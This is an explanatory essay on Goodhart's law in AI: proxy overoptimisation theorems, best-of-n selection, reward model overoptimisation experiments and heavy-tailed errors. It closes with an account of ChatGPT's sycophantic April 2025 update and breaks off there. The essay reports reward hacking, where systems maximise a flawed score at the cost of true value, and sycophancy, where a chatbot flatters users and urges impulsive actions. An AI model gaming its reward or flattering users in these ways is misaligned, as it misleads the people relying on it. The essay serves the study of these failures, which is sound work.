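Compactness leads to harm because it limits how high the proxy can go without losing true value. Among the feasible states with at least a given level of true value, one has the highest proxy, since a continuous function always reaches a maximum on a compact set. Lowering an unmentioned attribute slightly from that state frees resources to raise one that the proxy includes, as in the proof of Theorem 1. The result is feasible and has a higher proxy than any feasible state at or above the given level. A system that pushes the proxy as high as possible will eventually exceed that maximum, and it can do so only in states below the level. This argument requires the unmentioned attribute to start above its lower limit.

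If the collection is not compact, some route continues forever through states that are feasible and good enough. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell construct a proxy that keeps rising along such a route, so harm is no longer certain for that proxy. Neth gives a simple case in which x + y can be at most 5, true value is x + 2y and the proxy is y. The system can trade each unit of x for a unit of y, which is worth twice as much, and the rate never gets worse, so every option in such a list is worth taking.

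Diminishing returns are the usual reason the collection is compact. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define an attribute's *sensitivity* as the true value gained per unit of budget spent on it. In the feed, the trading rate s_C/s_A is revenue's sensitivity divided by diversity's. Given some technical assumptions, the compactness condition holds if every attribute's sensitivity falls towards zero as the attribute rises. This fall in sensitivity is the continuous counterpart of a list whose gains shrink towards zero.

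The paper presents the feed as an instance of Theorem 2, but the squares in the feed's budget don't quite fit the theorem. A diversity of −7 would use as much budget as a diversity of 7, so pushing diversity below zero would use up attention instead of freeing it. However low the limit was, the system would stop at zero and true value would still be 14.14. The feed is a good example of Theorem 1 and of overoptimisation, but unlimited loss requires a budget like Neth's, in which giving up more of an attribute always frees something.

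### Comparing the end with the start

Neth thinks compactness is the wrong condition for explaining why proxies fail. One of his two objections is that it is too weak. His small world satisfies compactness, yet maximising the proxy can still do good there. If x and y both start at 2, true value is 4, and maximising x raises it to 4.25. The lower limit on y prevents the system from doing worse. If both start at 3, true value falls from 6 to 4.25. The budget, the proxy and the final state are the same in both cases, so only the starting point decides whether people lose.

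Neth also argues that the condition is too strong, because it excludes any measure of value with a floor. Every feasible state is at least as good as the floor, and the set of feasible states is not compact because attributes can fall without limit. As an example, he replaces x + y with an S-shaped function of x + y that always lies between 0 and 1. This function ranks all states as before, so the best state and the proxy's final state don't change, and people still lose if they start from (3, 3), even though the compactness condition no longer holds.

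The second objection is less damaging than it looks. Theorem 2 is about losses of any size, and nobody can lose an unlimited amount on a scale with a lower limit. Neth shows that the theorem doesn't answer the question most people would ask, which is whether things will get worse than they are now.

Neth proposes two conditions closer to that question. *Minimal Balance* holds if, in every state with the highest possible true value, at least one unmentioned attribute is above its lower limit. By Theorem 1, maximising the proxy then can't lead to any of these states. He supports the condition by comparing attributes to parties bargaining over a fixed budget, where a good settlement would not leave every unrepresented party with nothing.

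Minimal Balance can fail even if an attribute the proxy omits has some value. In one of Neth's examples, the budget is 2^(x+3) + 2^y ≤ 20, true value is x + 2y, and the proxy is y. Here x uses so much of the budget for the value it adds that the best state has none of it. Maximising y leads to that same state, so ignoring x does no harm.

*Actual Balance* holds if some unmentioned attribute is now above its lower limit and every feasible state with that attribute at its limit is worse than the present one. Maximising the proxy must then leave things worse than they are now. In Neth's small world, the best state with y at zero is worth 4.25, so the condition holds if the present state is (3, 3) but fails if it is (2, 2). He connects the condition with Chesterton's Fence, in which a reformer should find out why a fence is there before removing it. The present arrangement may be far from ideal,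 but there is probably a reason it doesn't completely neglect anything important.

Actual Balance guarantees a loss but isn't necessary for one, as the feed that starts at 16 shows. If diversity alone fell to zero, the other three attributes could each rise to 5.77, for a true value of 17.32, which is higher than the starting value. The same is true for well-being. Neither attribute meets the condition, yet optimizing the proxy still lowers the true value to 14.14 because it drives both to zero. To predict that loss, we only need to know that the present state is better than any state in which *all* the unmentioned attributes are at their limits.

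The conditions also differ in how much information about value they require. Rescaling value can change whether Compactness holds, even if the order of states stays the same, as it does with the S-shaped function. No order-preserving rescaling affects Actual Balance, so someone can apply it knowing which of two feeds is better but not by how much. Minimal Balance requires only agreement on which states are best.

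Neth defines two kinds of *proxy loss* to measure the damage. The ideal loss is the highest possible true value minus the true value of the proxy's final state. The actual loss is the current true value minus the true value of that final state.

| Starting point | True value at the start | Best possible | Proxy's final state | Ideal loss | Actual loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small world, (2, 2) | 4 | 6.64 | 4.25 | 2.40 | −0.25 |
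| Small world, (3, 3) | 6 | 6.64 | 4.25 | 2.40 | 1.75 |
| The feed | 16 | 20 | 14.14 | 5.86 | 1.86 |

Neth uses the ideal loss to decide whether better measurement is worthwhile. If finding out and maximising true value reduces value by less than the ideal loss, it beats maximising the proxy, but leaving things alone may beat both. From (3, 3), perfect knowledge would improve matters by only 0.64. If obtaining it reduced value by 1, people would end with 5.64, compared with 4.25 if they maximised the proxy and 6 if they did nothing.

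All of these results concern the end of the process, as Neth acknowledges, and none of them predicts how soon the loss will appear. In the feed, true value is above its starting level until the proxy reaches 14, which is 99% of the way from 2 to its maximum. Whether true value falls along the way also depends on the route. From (2, 2), a system that first used up the spare budget would raise x to 4 and true value to 6, then lose 1.75 of that true value by sacrificing y. If it moved in a straight line to the same final state, true value would rise from 4 to 4.25 without ever falling.

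### Whether everything competes for one budget

The forum user vojtakovarik likes both papers but thinks they should be more explicit about one assumption, that cost rises with every attribute. His example is two neighbours who spend a month plotting to burn down each other's houses and then do it. If they gave up the plan, they would save effort and both have better houses. The model rules this out, because a state in which both houses are better has to cost more. Once such improvements are impossible by definition, he argues, it is a foregone conclusion that a strong optimiser will harm whatever it ignores.

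A NeurIPS reviewer of the original paper, *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020), made a similar complaint. The reviewer wrote that the theorems depend heavily on the assumptions that attributes always raise value and cost, and that a hasty reader could think the theorems show more than they do. The reviewer's plain-language version of Theorem 2 is nearly circular: moving very far is sure to do great harm unless there is some way to move very far without great harm. The reviewer still valued turning an intuition into a theorem, and later raised the paper's score.

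A commenter replying to vojtakovarik defends the assumption on physical grounds. Most goals benefit from more computation, which uses energy or some other limited resource, so getting more of what one wants always uses up more resources. But the commenter grants that this resource use can grow so slowly that there is plenty of room for improvements that harm nobody.

The model has some room for them. Suppose the feed starts with revenue and engagement quality at 1 and with diversity and well-being at 5, which uses only 52 of the 100 units of budget. The system can raise the first two to 5 without taking anything from the others, and true value goes from 12 to 20. If it then keeps raising the first two as far as it can, true value falls to 14.14, which is still higher than 12. The model does rule out getting more of everything with less budget.

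An invention that did this, such as a better way of matching posts to readers, would amount to a larger budget. If the budget of the feed that began with a true value of 16 grew from 100 to 128 while the system worked, revenue and engagement quality would each end at 8, with no diversity or well-being left. True value would again be 16. With a budget above 128, people would be better off than at the start. Theorem 1 holds in all these cases, but it no longer follows that people end up worse off.

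Readers have also questioned whether a system can move the attributes separately, since each setting in a real feed affects several attributes at once. Perhaps people lose interest in a feed that is too uniform, so that diversity can't fall below a third of revenue, and well-being can't fall below a third of engagement quality. The system would then end with revenue and engagement quality at 6.71 and the other two at 2.24. True value would be 17.89, above the starting 16. This protection lasts only until someone finds a way to keep people watching uniform content, and a more capable system is more likely to find one.

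### A complete proxy with the wrong weights

Putting all four attributes in the proxy may not solve the problem. Neth noted that a proxy can include everything that matters and still be too simple, for instance by giving equal weight to attributes that deserve different weights. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) extends the model to proxies that rise with every attribute people care about but may imply the wrong trade-offs between them.

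In the feed, true value gives all four attributes equal weight. If the proxy doubles revenue's weight, the system's final state is worth 18.90 instead of 20. Tripling the weight lowers this to 17.32, and multiplying it by ten lowers it to 12.81, which is worse than the 14.14 reached when the proxy leaves out diversity and well-being. A proxy that includes every attribute can therefore do worse than one that omits some, if its weights are wrong enough.

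Cross and colleagues show that if the attributes can't grow or fall without limit, a system with such a proxy ends at a state where no attribute can rise unless another falls. A suitably mistaken proxy can lead to any of these states, so the worst possible outcome is the worst of them. In the feed, the worst state has one attribute at 10 and the rest at zero, for a true value of 10. Their example is an AI system that runs a restaurant and has accurate figures for meals served and customer satisfaction. Some proxies that rise with both figures are highest when the system gives up satisfaction completely and serves as many cheap meals as it can.

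As Cross and colleagues acknowledge, these results show that bad proxies exist, not that designers are likely to choose them. Under their theorem, the system at least never wastes anything, and it can reach the worst available state only if the limits have an unusual shape. The feed's limits don't, because any proxy that rises with all four attributes will score almost anything above four zeros.

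The same paper describes a different failure, which comes from trusting the top-ranked option. Two trains approach a junction with two switches, and an AI system chooses one of the four possible settings. People rate three of them 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and rate the fourth, which causes a crash, 0. If a proxy matches the first three ratings but gives the crash a 1, it is correct on three quarters of the settings, but the system will still choose the crash. Each added switch doubles the number of settings, and one such error among them is enough to make the system choose a crash.

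Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) show in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* that a sufficiently capable system with a fixed goal tends towards catastrophe unless its designers supply an impractical amount of information about what they want. Their result likewise doesn't depend on an omitted attribute.

### Changing the proxy along the way

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider two ways to avoid the loss. One is to make the system leave every unmentioned attribute unchanged, so that any gain on a suitable proxy is also a gain in true value. But in the feed that starts at 16, diversity and well-being already take up 98 of the 100 units of budget. If they have to stay at 7, revenue and engagement quality can't rise, so this method prevents the loss but allows no improvement. A NeurIPS reviewer pointed out another problem, which arises when the world changes by itself. If the height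 of a growing tree is an unmentioned attribute, the system will have to keep cutting the tree.

The other way is to change the proxy as the feed changes. At regular intervals, the designers look at the current state and keep the proxy, replace it or switch the system off. This guarantees nothing without further assumptions, because a system could destroy a great deal of diversity for a tiny increase in revenue before anyone reacted. The only safe choice would then be to switch it off immediately. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume an *efficient* system, which reduces the attributes missing from the proxy only as much as it must to raise the proxy.

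In an efficient system, a good proxy provably consists of the attributes with the highest sensitivities, meaning those for which a unit of budget currently adds the most true value. Near the current state, any change that raises this proxy also raises true value. At the start of the feed, revenue and engagement quality each have a sensitivity of 0.5, while diversity and well-being each have a sensitivity of 0.07. The designers' original proxy was therefore exactly right at first and became wrong only after all four attributes had reached 5. Switching the system off at that point would have given them the best possible feed.

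The method doesn't always reach the best state. Suppose the designers can put at most two attributes in a proxy, and the feed has revenue, engagement quality and diversity at 4 and well-being at 7.21, for a true value of 19.21. The first three attributes are equally sensitive, so any proxy made of two of them leaves out the third, and the system might raise those two by lowering the third. The method therefore can't guarantee further improvement from this state, which is 0.79 short of the best feed.

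Combining the two methods solves this. The designers put the most and the least sensitive attributes in the proxy, and the system keeps the others unchanged. In this feed they could start with revenue and well-being. The system maximises their sum, which brings both to 5.83 and true value to 19.66. Next the designers pair engagement quality with well-being, and both go to 5. Pairing revenue with diversity then brings those two to 5, and true value reaches 20. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this procedure always converges to the best state when true value and cost have suitable shapes. The system must also change the world slowly enough for people to keep up, and must not interfere when they change its proxy.

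Neth objects that people use a proxy because they lack the measurements this remedy requires. Different attributes enter the proxy at different times, so the designers must be able to measure all of them. They must also know the sensitivities, which depend on true value. To hold the remaining attributes constant, the system must be able to identify them. A NeurIPS reviewer had made much the same point in 2020, adding that designers who knew the true value function could use it as the proxy.

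The objection holds for the proofs, but a rougher version of the remedy could work with much less information. The feed's designers only need to judge whether a little more attention is now worth more when spent on diversity or on revenue, and a mistake near the break-even point loses little value. If they didn't notice until diversity was worth twice as much as revenue at the margin, and well-being twice as much as engagement quality, true value would be 18.97, about 5% below the best. Neth accepts that changing proxies can sometimes prevent failure, and also suggests the less demanding rule of stopping when things seem to be getting worse. Neither a rough comparison nor several proxies would help with an attribute the designers have never thought of, because they won't include it at any stage.

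## Chatbot answers ranked by a learned score

Unlike the system that adjusts the feed, a chatbot can be given a list of options to rank. The developer has the chatbot write n answers to the same question, scores each one and shows the user only the answer with the highest score. Researchers call this *best-of-n*, and it is the simplest ranked list in AI.

The score comes from a *reward model*, a language model adapted to output a number instead of text. To train one, a developer shows people pairs of answers, asks which they prefer, and adjusts the model until the preferred answers tend to score higher. In the usual formula, people prefer answer A to answer B with probability 1/(1 + e^(−lead)), where the lead is A's score minus B's. A one-point lead gives a probability of 73%, and a three-point lead gives 95%. The score serves as a proxy because checking whether an answer is correct and useful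 can take a person a long time.

Choosing this way works well at first. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, reports that people liked the results significantly more when it picked the highest-scoring of only four answers. With WebGPT, an early system that browsed the web, picking the highest-scoring of 64 answers worked better than using a version trained by reinforcement learning.

Best-of-n shows the user only the top-scoring answer, so it cannot go too far down its list. All the risk is in that one answer, and it can grow with n because the highest score becomes more extreme. A hidden side effect that is equally bad for every option was the whole problem for the booking firm. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that it does no damage here because it leaves the order of the answers unchanged. Best-of-n does harm only when errors in the score favour bad answers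 over good ones.

### Measuring how hard the selection pushes

To compare best-of-n with other methods, researchers use the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence* to measure how far the chosen answers differ from what the chatbot writes without selection. It is the average of the logarithm of each possible answer's new probability divided by its old one, weighted by the new probabilities. With natural logarithms, the unit is the *nat*. If a developer accepted only answers from the top sixteenth of scores, each would become 16 times as likely as before, and the divergence would be log 16, or 2.8 nats.

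Best-of-16 is a little gentler, because the best of 16 answers doesn't always come from the top sixteenth. The usual formula is:

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

This gives about 1.8 nats for n = 16, 3.2 for n = 64, 5.9 for n = 1,000 and 10 for n = 60,000. For large n, each further nat requires nearly three times as many answers. To derive the formula, let u be an answer's rank among all the answers the chatbot might write, from 0 for the lowest score to 1 for the highest. Best-of-n multiplies that answer's probability by n × u^(n−1). The logarithm of this factor is log n + (n − 1) log u, and log u averages −1/n among winning answers.

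Many papers treated the formula as exact until Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (2024) that it is only an upper bound. In their counterexample, a model gives one of two answers, one good and one bad, with equal probability. The best of n is the good answer unless all n are bad, so the divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit as n increases.

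The formula is nearly right when the n answers are almost certain to differ. If no answer has a probability above δ, the formula overstates the divergence by at most 2n(n − 1)δ. For n = 16 and δ of one in a million, that is under 0.0005 nats. The formula is therefore safe to use for long answers and moderate n, but not for yes-or-no questions. Beirami and colleagues also show that the best of n answers outscores a fresh answer at most n/(n + 1) of the time. This limit is 94% for n = 16 and 98% for n = 64, so generating more than a few dozen answers can raise the win rate only slightly.

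### The gold-model experiments of 2022

Finding out when true value starts to fall requires measuring it, and paying people to judge that many answers is expensive. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the people with a second, larger reward model and defined true value as the score from this "gold" model. It had 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the higher-scoring answer as the better one. They then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of these labels. Finally, they optimised answers from models in the GPT-3 family to score highly on one of the smaller reward models, and checked how those answers scored on the gold model.

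They tested two methods of optimisation. One was best-of-n. The other was reinforcement learning, which changes the chatbot itself in many small steps so that it writes high-scoring answers more often. With both methods the gold score rose and then fell, while the small model's score kept rising. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, these curves fit the gold score, measured from its starting level:

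Best-of-n: d × (α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: d × (α − β log d)

The constants α and β differ between the two methods. For best-of-n, α is how steeply the gold score rises at first and β is how quickly the gains diminish. The curve peaks at d = α/2β, where the gain is α²/4β, and the gain falls to zero at twice that distance, or four times the divergence. For reinforcement learning, the curve peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1), and the gain falls to zero at 7.4 times the peak's divergence.

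As an invented example, if α is 1 and β is 0.2, best-of-n peaks at 6.25 nats, or about 1,400 answers, with a gain of 1.25. Best-of-16 already gains 0.99. With 60,000 answers the gain is still 1.16, and it would take about 200 billion answers to lose it all. On a curve like this, oversampling wastes a great deal of computing but loses little true value, because the divergence grows very slowly with n, a limit that reinforcement learning lacks.

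Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it predicted the results well when they extended the experiment to n = 60,000. With larger reward models, β shrank smoothly, so the gains wore off more slowly and the best gold scores were higher. More training data also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the reward models were barely better than chance. A larger chatbot gained less from selection because its answers were better to begin with, but its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence as a smaller one's.

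Reinforcement learning needed far more divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement, so the two methods' divergences in nats aren't directly comparable. In OpenAI's experience with tasks such as summarisation, reinforcement learning typically reached about 10 nats before the true objective began to fall. Penalising divergence worked like stopping early and did not raise the gold score the chatbot could reach at a given divergence.

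The smooth curves are averages over many questions, and results for single questions are much messier. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", the highest proxy score among 10 answers was 0.23, for "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. Among 100 answers, the highest proxy score was 0.90, for an answer about a tornado with a gold score of −0.34. Among 30,000, it was 0.95, for an answer about a pothole with a gold score of 0.55, higher than the sponge's.

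Most people would prefer the sponge, so the gold model is itself a proxy. Gao and colleagues call this the main limitation of their work. They measured the loss from imitating the gold model badly. Any gap between the gold model's labels and what people want adds to that loss.

### Replications with other methods and larger models

The same rise and fall has since appeared with other ways of scoring and training. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) covers methods that train the chatbot directly on people's comparisons, without a separate reward model. The reinforcement-learning curve also fits these methods, with GPT-4's judgements in place of the gold score. A quadratic in d fits about equally well, so the exact formula matters less than the rise and fall.

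*Rubric Dropout* (2026) reports on reinforcement learning with a rubric, a checklist of points that a good answer should cover. In a medical test, the gold score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the proxy score kept rising to 72%. The gap between them widened from 29 to 44 percentage points, so the final gold score was about 28%. That loss was small, but in a science test the gold score fell 22 points from its peak within 600 steps.

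Gao and colleagues had found no clean rule for how the amount of training data affects the peak. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) looked for one with newer and larger models in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. Their gold model had 70 billion parameters and their proxies had 0.6 to 4 billion. They trained the proxies on up to 300,000 comparisons and tested them on 128 new questions with 8,192 answers each. For each proxy, they found the n that gave the highest gold score.

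This peak rises roughly linearly with √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons, so it grows very slowly. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises √(log M) from 2.5 to 3.6, and reaching 4 would take about 9 million. The evidence for slow growth is strong, since growth in proportion to M or √M fits much worse. The evidence for the square root around the logarithm is weaker, since plain log M fits about equally well with the smallest proxies.

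Aouad and colleagues also explain why growth should be slow. Suppose the true values of the possible answers are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ. If K is the divergence and p is the fraction of all answers that suit a given question, the average gain over an unselected answer is at most:

σ × √(2 × the smaller of K and log(1 + 2pM))

The limit from the divergence K applies even to a perfect score. For best-of-16, the limit is 1.92σ, and a perfect score would achieve 1.77σ. The limit from M arises because M comparisons give information about at most 2M answers, and the best of N normal draws grows only like √(2 log N). The practical advice is to let the divergence grow in step with log M, since allowing less gives up improvement and allowing more risks overoptimisation.

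### Where in the ranking the trouble lies

A reward model can score almost every answer accurately and still do badly under best-of-n, which selects the highest-scoring of n answers. Suppose an answer's quality equals its place in the ranking, from 0 at the bottom to 1 at the top, except that the top 1% are worthless answers that the reward model scores too highly. The average quality is 0.49 for a random answer, 0.76 for the highest-scoring of 4, and 0.81 for the highest-scoring of 10. It falls to 0.51 with 64 answers, because the selected answer comes from the top 1% about half the time, and to 0.08 with 256.

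Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) prove the general version in *Whether or Where?*. Suppose answers are ranked from lowest score to highest, and their average true value is plotted against rank. The curve for best-of-n can't have more peaks and dips than this plot, so true value can fall as n grows only if the plot falls somewhere. Only the ranks matter, so rescaling the scores without changing their order has no effect.

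*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) goes further and states that, as n grows, true value can only rise, fall, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. That is too strong as a general rule. Suppose the bottom half of the ranking is worthless, the next 49% is worth 1, and the top 1% is worthless except for the top 0.001%, which is worth 1. True value is then 0.90 for the best of 10, 0.01 for the best of 1,000 and nearly 1 for the best of a million. The four patterns are the only possible ones when the plot turns at most once.

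The answers that real reward models rank highest are worse than average less often than the gold-model curves might suggest. Gui and colleagues examined 13 reward models on five tasks with checkable answers, using 32 answers per question. The top eighth of the ranking was worse than an average answer in only six of the 65 combinations of model and task, all of which involved writing code.

Only one of the six clearly rose and then fell. It peaked at the best of 2 and had lost 5.9 percentage points of correctness by the best of 32. Three others reduced correctness from the start. One of these, InternLM2-7B, lost 17.1 points, and a far larger model, Nemotron-340B, lost 7.6. Someone looking only for a rise followed by a fall would have missed these three.

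Part of the contrast with the 2022 experiments comes from the strength of selection. Choosing the best of 32 answers is only 2.5 nats, against 10 nats for Gao and colleagues' largest n. In a separate test on mathematics problems, Gui and colleagues went up to 256 answers, or 4.5 nats, and found no clear decline for any of four reward models that saw both question and answer. One declined when it saw only the answer, but not when they hid the question and kept the usual chat format, so the missing format may have caused the decline. These results don't show that larger n would be safe, because a defect in the top thousandth of answers is almost invisible until n approaches a thousand.

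### When a score of 4 is worth 2

The optimiser's curse makes a high score misleading even when the ranking has no bad top. Suppose each answer's score is its true value plus an error, and that the two are independent, normally distributed around zero and equally variable. An answer that scores 4 is then worth 2 on average. A high score needs either a good answer or a lucky error, and when both vary equally, each accounts for half of it. In general the expected true value is:

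score × (variance of true value) / (variance of true value + variance of error)

Gao and colleagues prove this and use it to interpret their curves. If both standard deviations are 1, the best of 16 answers has an average score of 2.50 and an average true value of 1.25. For the best of 1,000, the averages are 4.58 and 2.29. The gap between score and true value grows with n, but the true value also rises, so this kind of error cannot explain a falling gold score. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall to the extremal mechanism, in which selection reaches unusual answers that the reward model's training did not cover.

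As in the booking firm's case, side effects that average zero and are independent of the gain cause no such shrinkage, so an option with a gain of exactly 4 is worth 4 on average. True value is m + h whether h comes from measurement error or a side effect, but the two differ in what they are independent of. Measurement error (−h) is independent of true value, so when the score is high, the error tends to be positive and h negative. A side effect may be independent of the score, in which case a high score is no evidence about it. A chooser should therefore mark down a noisy estimate but not a well-measured gain.

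### Thin and thick tails

The rule of halves depends on normal distributions, in which very large errors are extremely rare. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) study other error distributions. They use the same model, score = true value + error, but write it as M = G + ξ, for measure, goal and discrepancy. In all but one of their theorems, the error is independent of the true value.

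The important property of the error is its *tail*, meaning how quickly very large errors become rare. Suppose good answers are worth 1, bad answers are worth 0 and the two are equally common. An answer that scores 10 is either good with an error of 9 or bad with an error of 10. The table gives the odds that it is good.

| Error | Odds of a good answer at a score of 10 | Odds at a score of 100 | True value as selection gets stricter |
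|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, standard deviation 1 | 13,000 to 1 | 10^43 to 1 | Rises to the maximum |
| Exponential, average 1 | 2.7 to 1 | 2.7 to 1 | Levels off below the maximum |
| Power law, density falling as 1/x⁴ | 1.5 to 1 | 1.04 to 1 | Rises, then returns to the average |

If the error has a thick tail, such as a power law, an error of 100 is almost as likely as an error of 99, so an extreme score is almost useless for judging the answer. El-Mhamdi and Hoang call Goodhart's law weak when further optimisation is useless and strong when it is harmful. The law is weak in the exponential case but strong in the power-law case, because there, among the highest scores, a higher score goes with a lower true value.

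These results hold only if an answer's true value has an upper limit. If very good answers are common enough that true value has a thicker tail than the error, a very high score usually does mean a very good answer.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang derive a rough limit on how selective to be when errors are thick-tailed and true value is limited. The chooser should accept at least a fraction of about √(1/ρ² − 1) of the options, where ρ is the correlation between score and true value. Even a correlation of 0.9 would justify nothing stricter than the top 49%, and selecting the top 1% would require a correlation of 0.99995. The limit does not apply to normal errors, so a developer can't use the correlation alone to decide how many answers to sample.

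Gui and colleagues find the same three outcomes for best-of-n, and their simulations show that true value may not start to fall until n is large. With the thickest tails they tried, it started falling well before n = 512. With a tail only slightly thicker than a normal distribution's, it was still rising at n = 512, although in theory it must eventually return to the average.

### Errors that depend on the answer

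These independent errors can cancel the benefit of best-of-n, but they can't make it worse than picking an answer at random. With the same error, a better answer scores higher than a worse one, so better answers are always at least as likely to be chosen. When selecting with a reward model gives worse answers than random choice from the start, as it did with some models on code, the model's errors must depend on the quality of the answer.

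A learned score can favor bad answers at the top even if its errors average zero. Suppose good and bad answers are equally common, and the score's errors are normal with mean zero. Good answers are worth 1 and their errors have a standard deviation of 0.5, while bad answers are worth 0 and their errors have a standard deviation of 2. Among answers that score above 0, 66% are good. Above 2, only 13% are good, and above 4 practically none are. Bad answers get more extreme scores in both directions, and best-of-n selects only from the high end. Gui and colleagues prove that with normal errors, the highest scores eventually go to the answers with the most variable errors.

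El-Mhamdi and Hoang's only theorem that lets the error depend on the true value has a more extreme result. In it, the error averages zero and has the same variance at every level of true value, but its tail is thicker for worse options. The expected true value then falls without limit as the selected scores rise.

They also simulate a recommendation system whose developers underestimate how much stated preferences drift towards what users have already seen. The developers' measure correlates at 0.8 with true user satisfaction across 100,000 possible settings. The setting that scores highest on the measure has a true satisfaction of 986, while the best setting reaches 56,539.

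Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, study dependent errors more systematically, again with M = G + ξ. They redefine the terms by what happens to true value as the required score rises. In the *benign* case, the score loses its correlation with true value among the top options, but true value still approaches its maximum. In the *weak* case, true value stays below some level that is less than its maximum, and in the *strong* case, it falls toward its minimum. When true value returns to its average, which the 2024 paper called strong, the case is only weak under these definitions.

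Majka and El-Mhamdi find that the outcome is benign when true value and error are jointly normal, even if the two are correlated. They assume that true value varies more than the error. If a is the variance of true value, b the variance of the error and c their covariance, the expected true value at a high score is about (a + c)/(a + b + 2c) times the score. With a = b = 1 and c = 0, the factor is one half, which is the rule of halves.

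The assumption about the variances is essential. If a is 1, b is 4 and c is −1.5, the multiplier is −0.25, and an answer that scores 4 is worth −1 on average. Worse answers then have errors so much larger that they outscore the better ones.

In their example of the strong case, true value is never negative and averages 1, while the error has a thick tail and tends to be larger when true value is small. As the required score rises, expected true value approaches zero. If the error had an equally thick tail but were independent of true value, expected true value would fall back only to 1. In this example, expected true value falls faster when the error's tail is thinner, so a thinner tail is not always safer when the error depends on the answer.

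### A penalty for departing from the original model

Developers who use reinforcement learning usually subtract from the reward a penalty proportional to the KL divergence from the original model, which keeps the chatbot close to that model. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, ask whether this protects against errors in the reward. They write U = V + X, where U is the reward, V the true value and X the error, with the same signs as before. They call a distribution *heavy-tailed* if the chance of an extreme value falls more slowly than any exponential.

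If errors make the reward heavy-tailed, the penalty can fail completely. Suppose the original model gives an answer with a reward above 1,000 once in a billion times. A new model that gives such answers 1% of the time, and otherwise behaves as before, raises the average reward by about 10 or more. It diverges from the original by only 0.15 nats, far less than best-of-16 does. If the original model gives answers with rewards above a million once in 10^18 times, the new model can get the same increase by giving them once in 100,000 times, with a divergence of only 0.0003 nats.

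The average reward can thus become arbitrarily high while the divergence goes to zero. If true value is light-tailed, it can barely change at such a small divergence, so almost all of the increase is error. This holds even if the error depends on true value. The proof shows that such models exist but doesn't show that training will produce them.

The reassuring result needs more assumptions. If true value and error are independent and light-tailed, and true value has no upper limit, then weakening the penalty lets true value rise without limit. Kwa and colleagues think independence probably fails in practice, and they show that error that is only unbiased and light-tailed is not enough to guarantee this result.

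They also tested two open reward models and found mostly light tails. A deliberate search for inputs with extreme rewards found none that a model could usefully exploit. Using the best of them 1% of the time would have required 13 nats of KL divergence and raised the average reward by less than 0.03.

If reward models have light tails, independent errors can't explain the decline that Gao and colleagues measured. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that the errors aren't independent, because answers with large errors may have features that people dislike. They also say that OpenAI's reward models may have had heavier tails than the open ones, or that a better search might find heavy tails in the open ones too. The tests with code answers support the first explanation, since some reward models did worse than random in them, which independent errors can't cause.

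### Slightly wrong weights

As with the feed, an error can also come from weighting the right things wrongly. Suppose a chatbot has a fixed number of words to divide between explanation and examples, the two matter equally, and the value of each grows with the logarithm of its length. The best answer splits the words evenly. If the reward model gives examples 20% too much weight, the highest-scoring answer spends 55% of its words on them, which makes it as good as an evenly split answer that is 0.4% shorter. If examples get double weight, the equivalent reduction in length is 6%, and if they get ten times the weight, it is 42%.

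With this kind of value, the best share for each part is its share of the total weight, and the loss from using the wrong shares is the total true weight times the KL divergence of the true shares from the wrong ones. This gives a simple estimate for an answer with many parts. Let k be the number of parts, and let the logarithms of their true weights vary around zero with standard deviation η. If the reward model multiplies each weight by an independent random factor whose logarithm has average zero and standard deviation σ, the average loss is about:

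k × e^(η²/2) × σ²/2

The first two terms are the average total weight, so the loss per unit of weight is about σ²/2. Typical errors of 10% in the weights cause a loss equivalent to 0.5% of the answer's length. The loss is 12% at σ = 0.5 and 39% at σ = 1. The estimate works best with many parts and modest errors.

Small errors reduce true value only slightly because it is nearly flat around the best division, as it was around the break-even point. If the reward model gives one part no weight, the highest-scoring answer leaves that part out, and the logarithm makes the loss unlimited.

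## The ChatGPT update withdrawn in April 2025

OpenAI trains ChatGPT on several reward signals, and in April 2025 a change in the balance between them made the chatbot flatter its users. The change came in an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, which the company finished releasing on 25 April. When someone jokingly asked about opening a café that would serve soggy cereal, ChatGPT answered that the idea "has potential", according to *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. Complaints came quickly, and OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

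This fault is usually called *sycophancy*, a chatbot's tendency to please users by flattering them, agreeing with them or favouring their side of a question, at the expense of good advice. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated GPT-4o not only flattered users but also validated doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions.

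### How OpenAI built and chose the update

OpenAI updates ChatGPT partly through reinforcement learning, using reward signals for whether answers are correct, helpful, safe and liked by users. The company tests many small adjustments separately, combines them into one model, and then evaluates that model as a whole.

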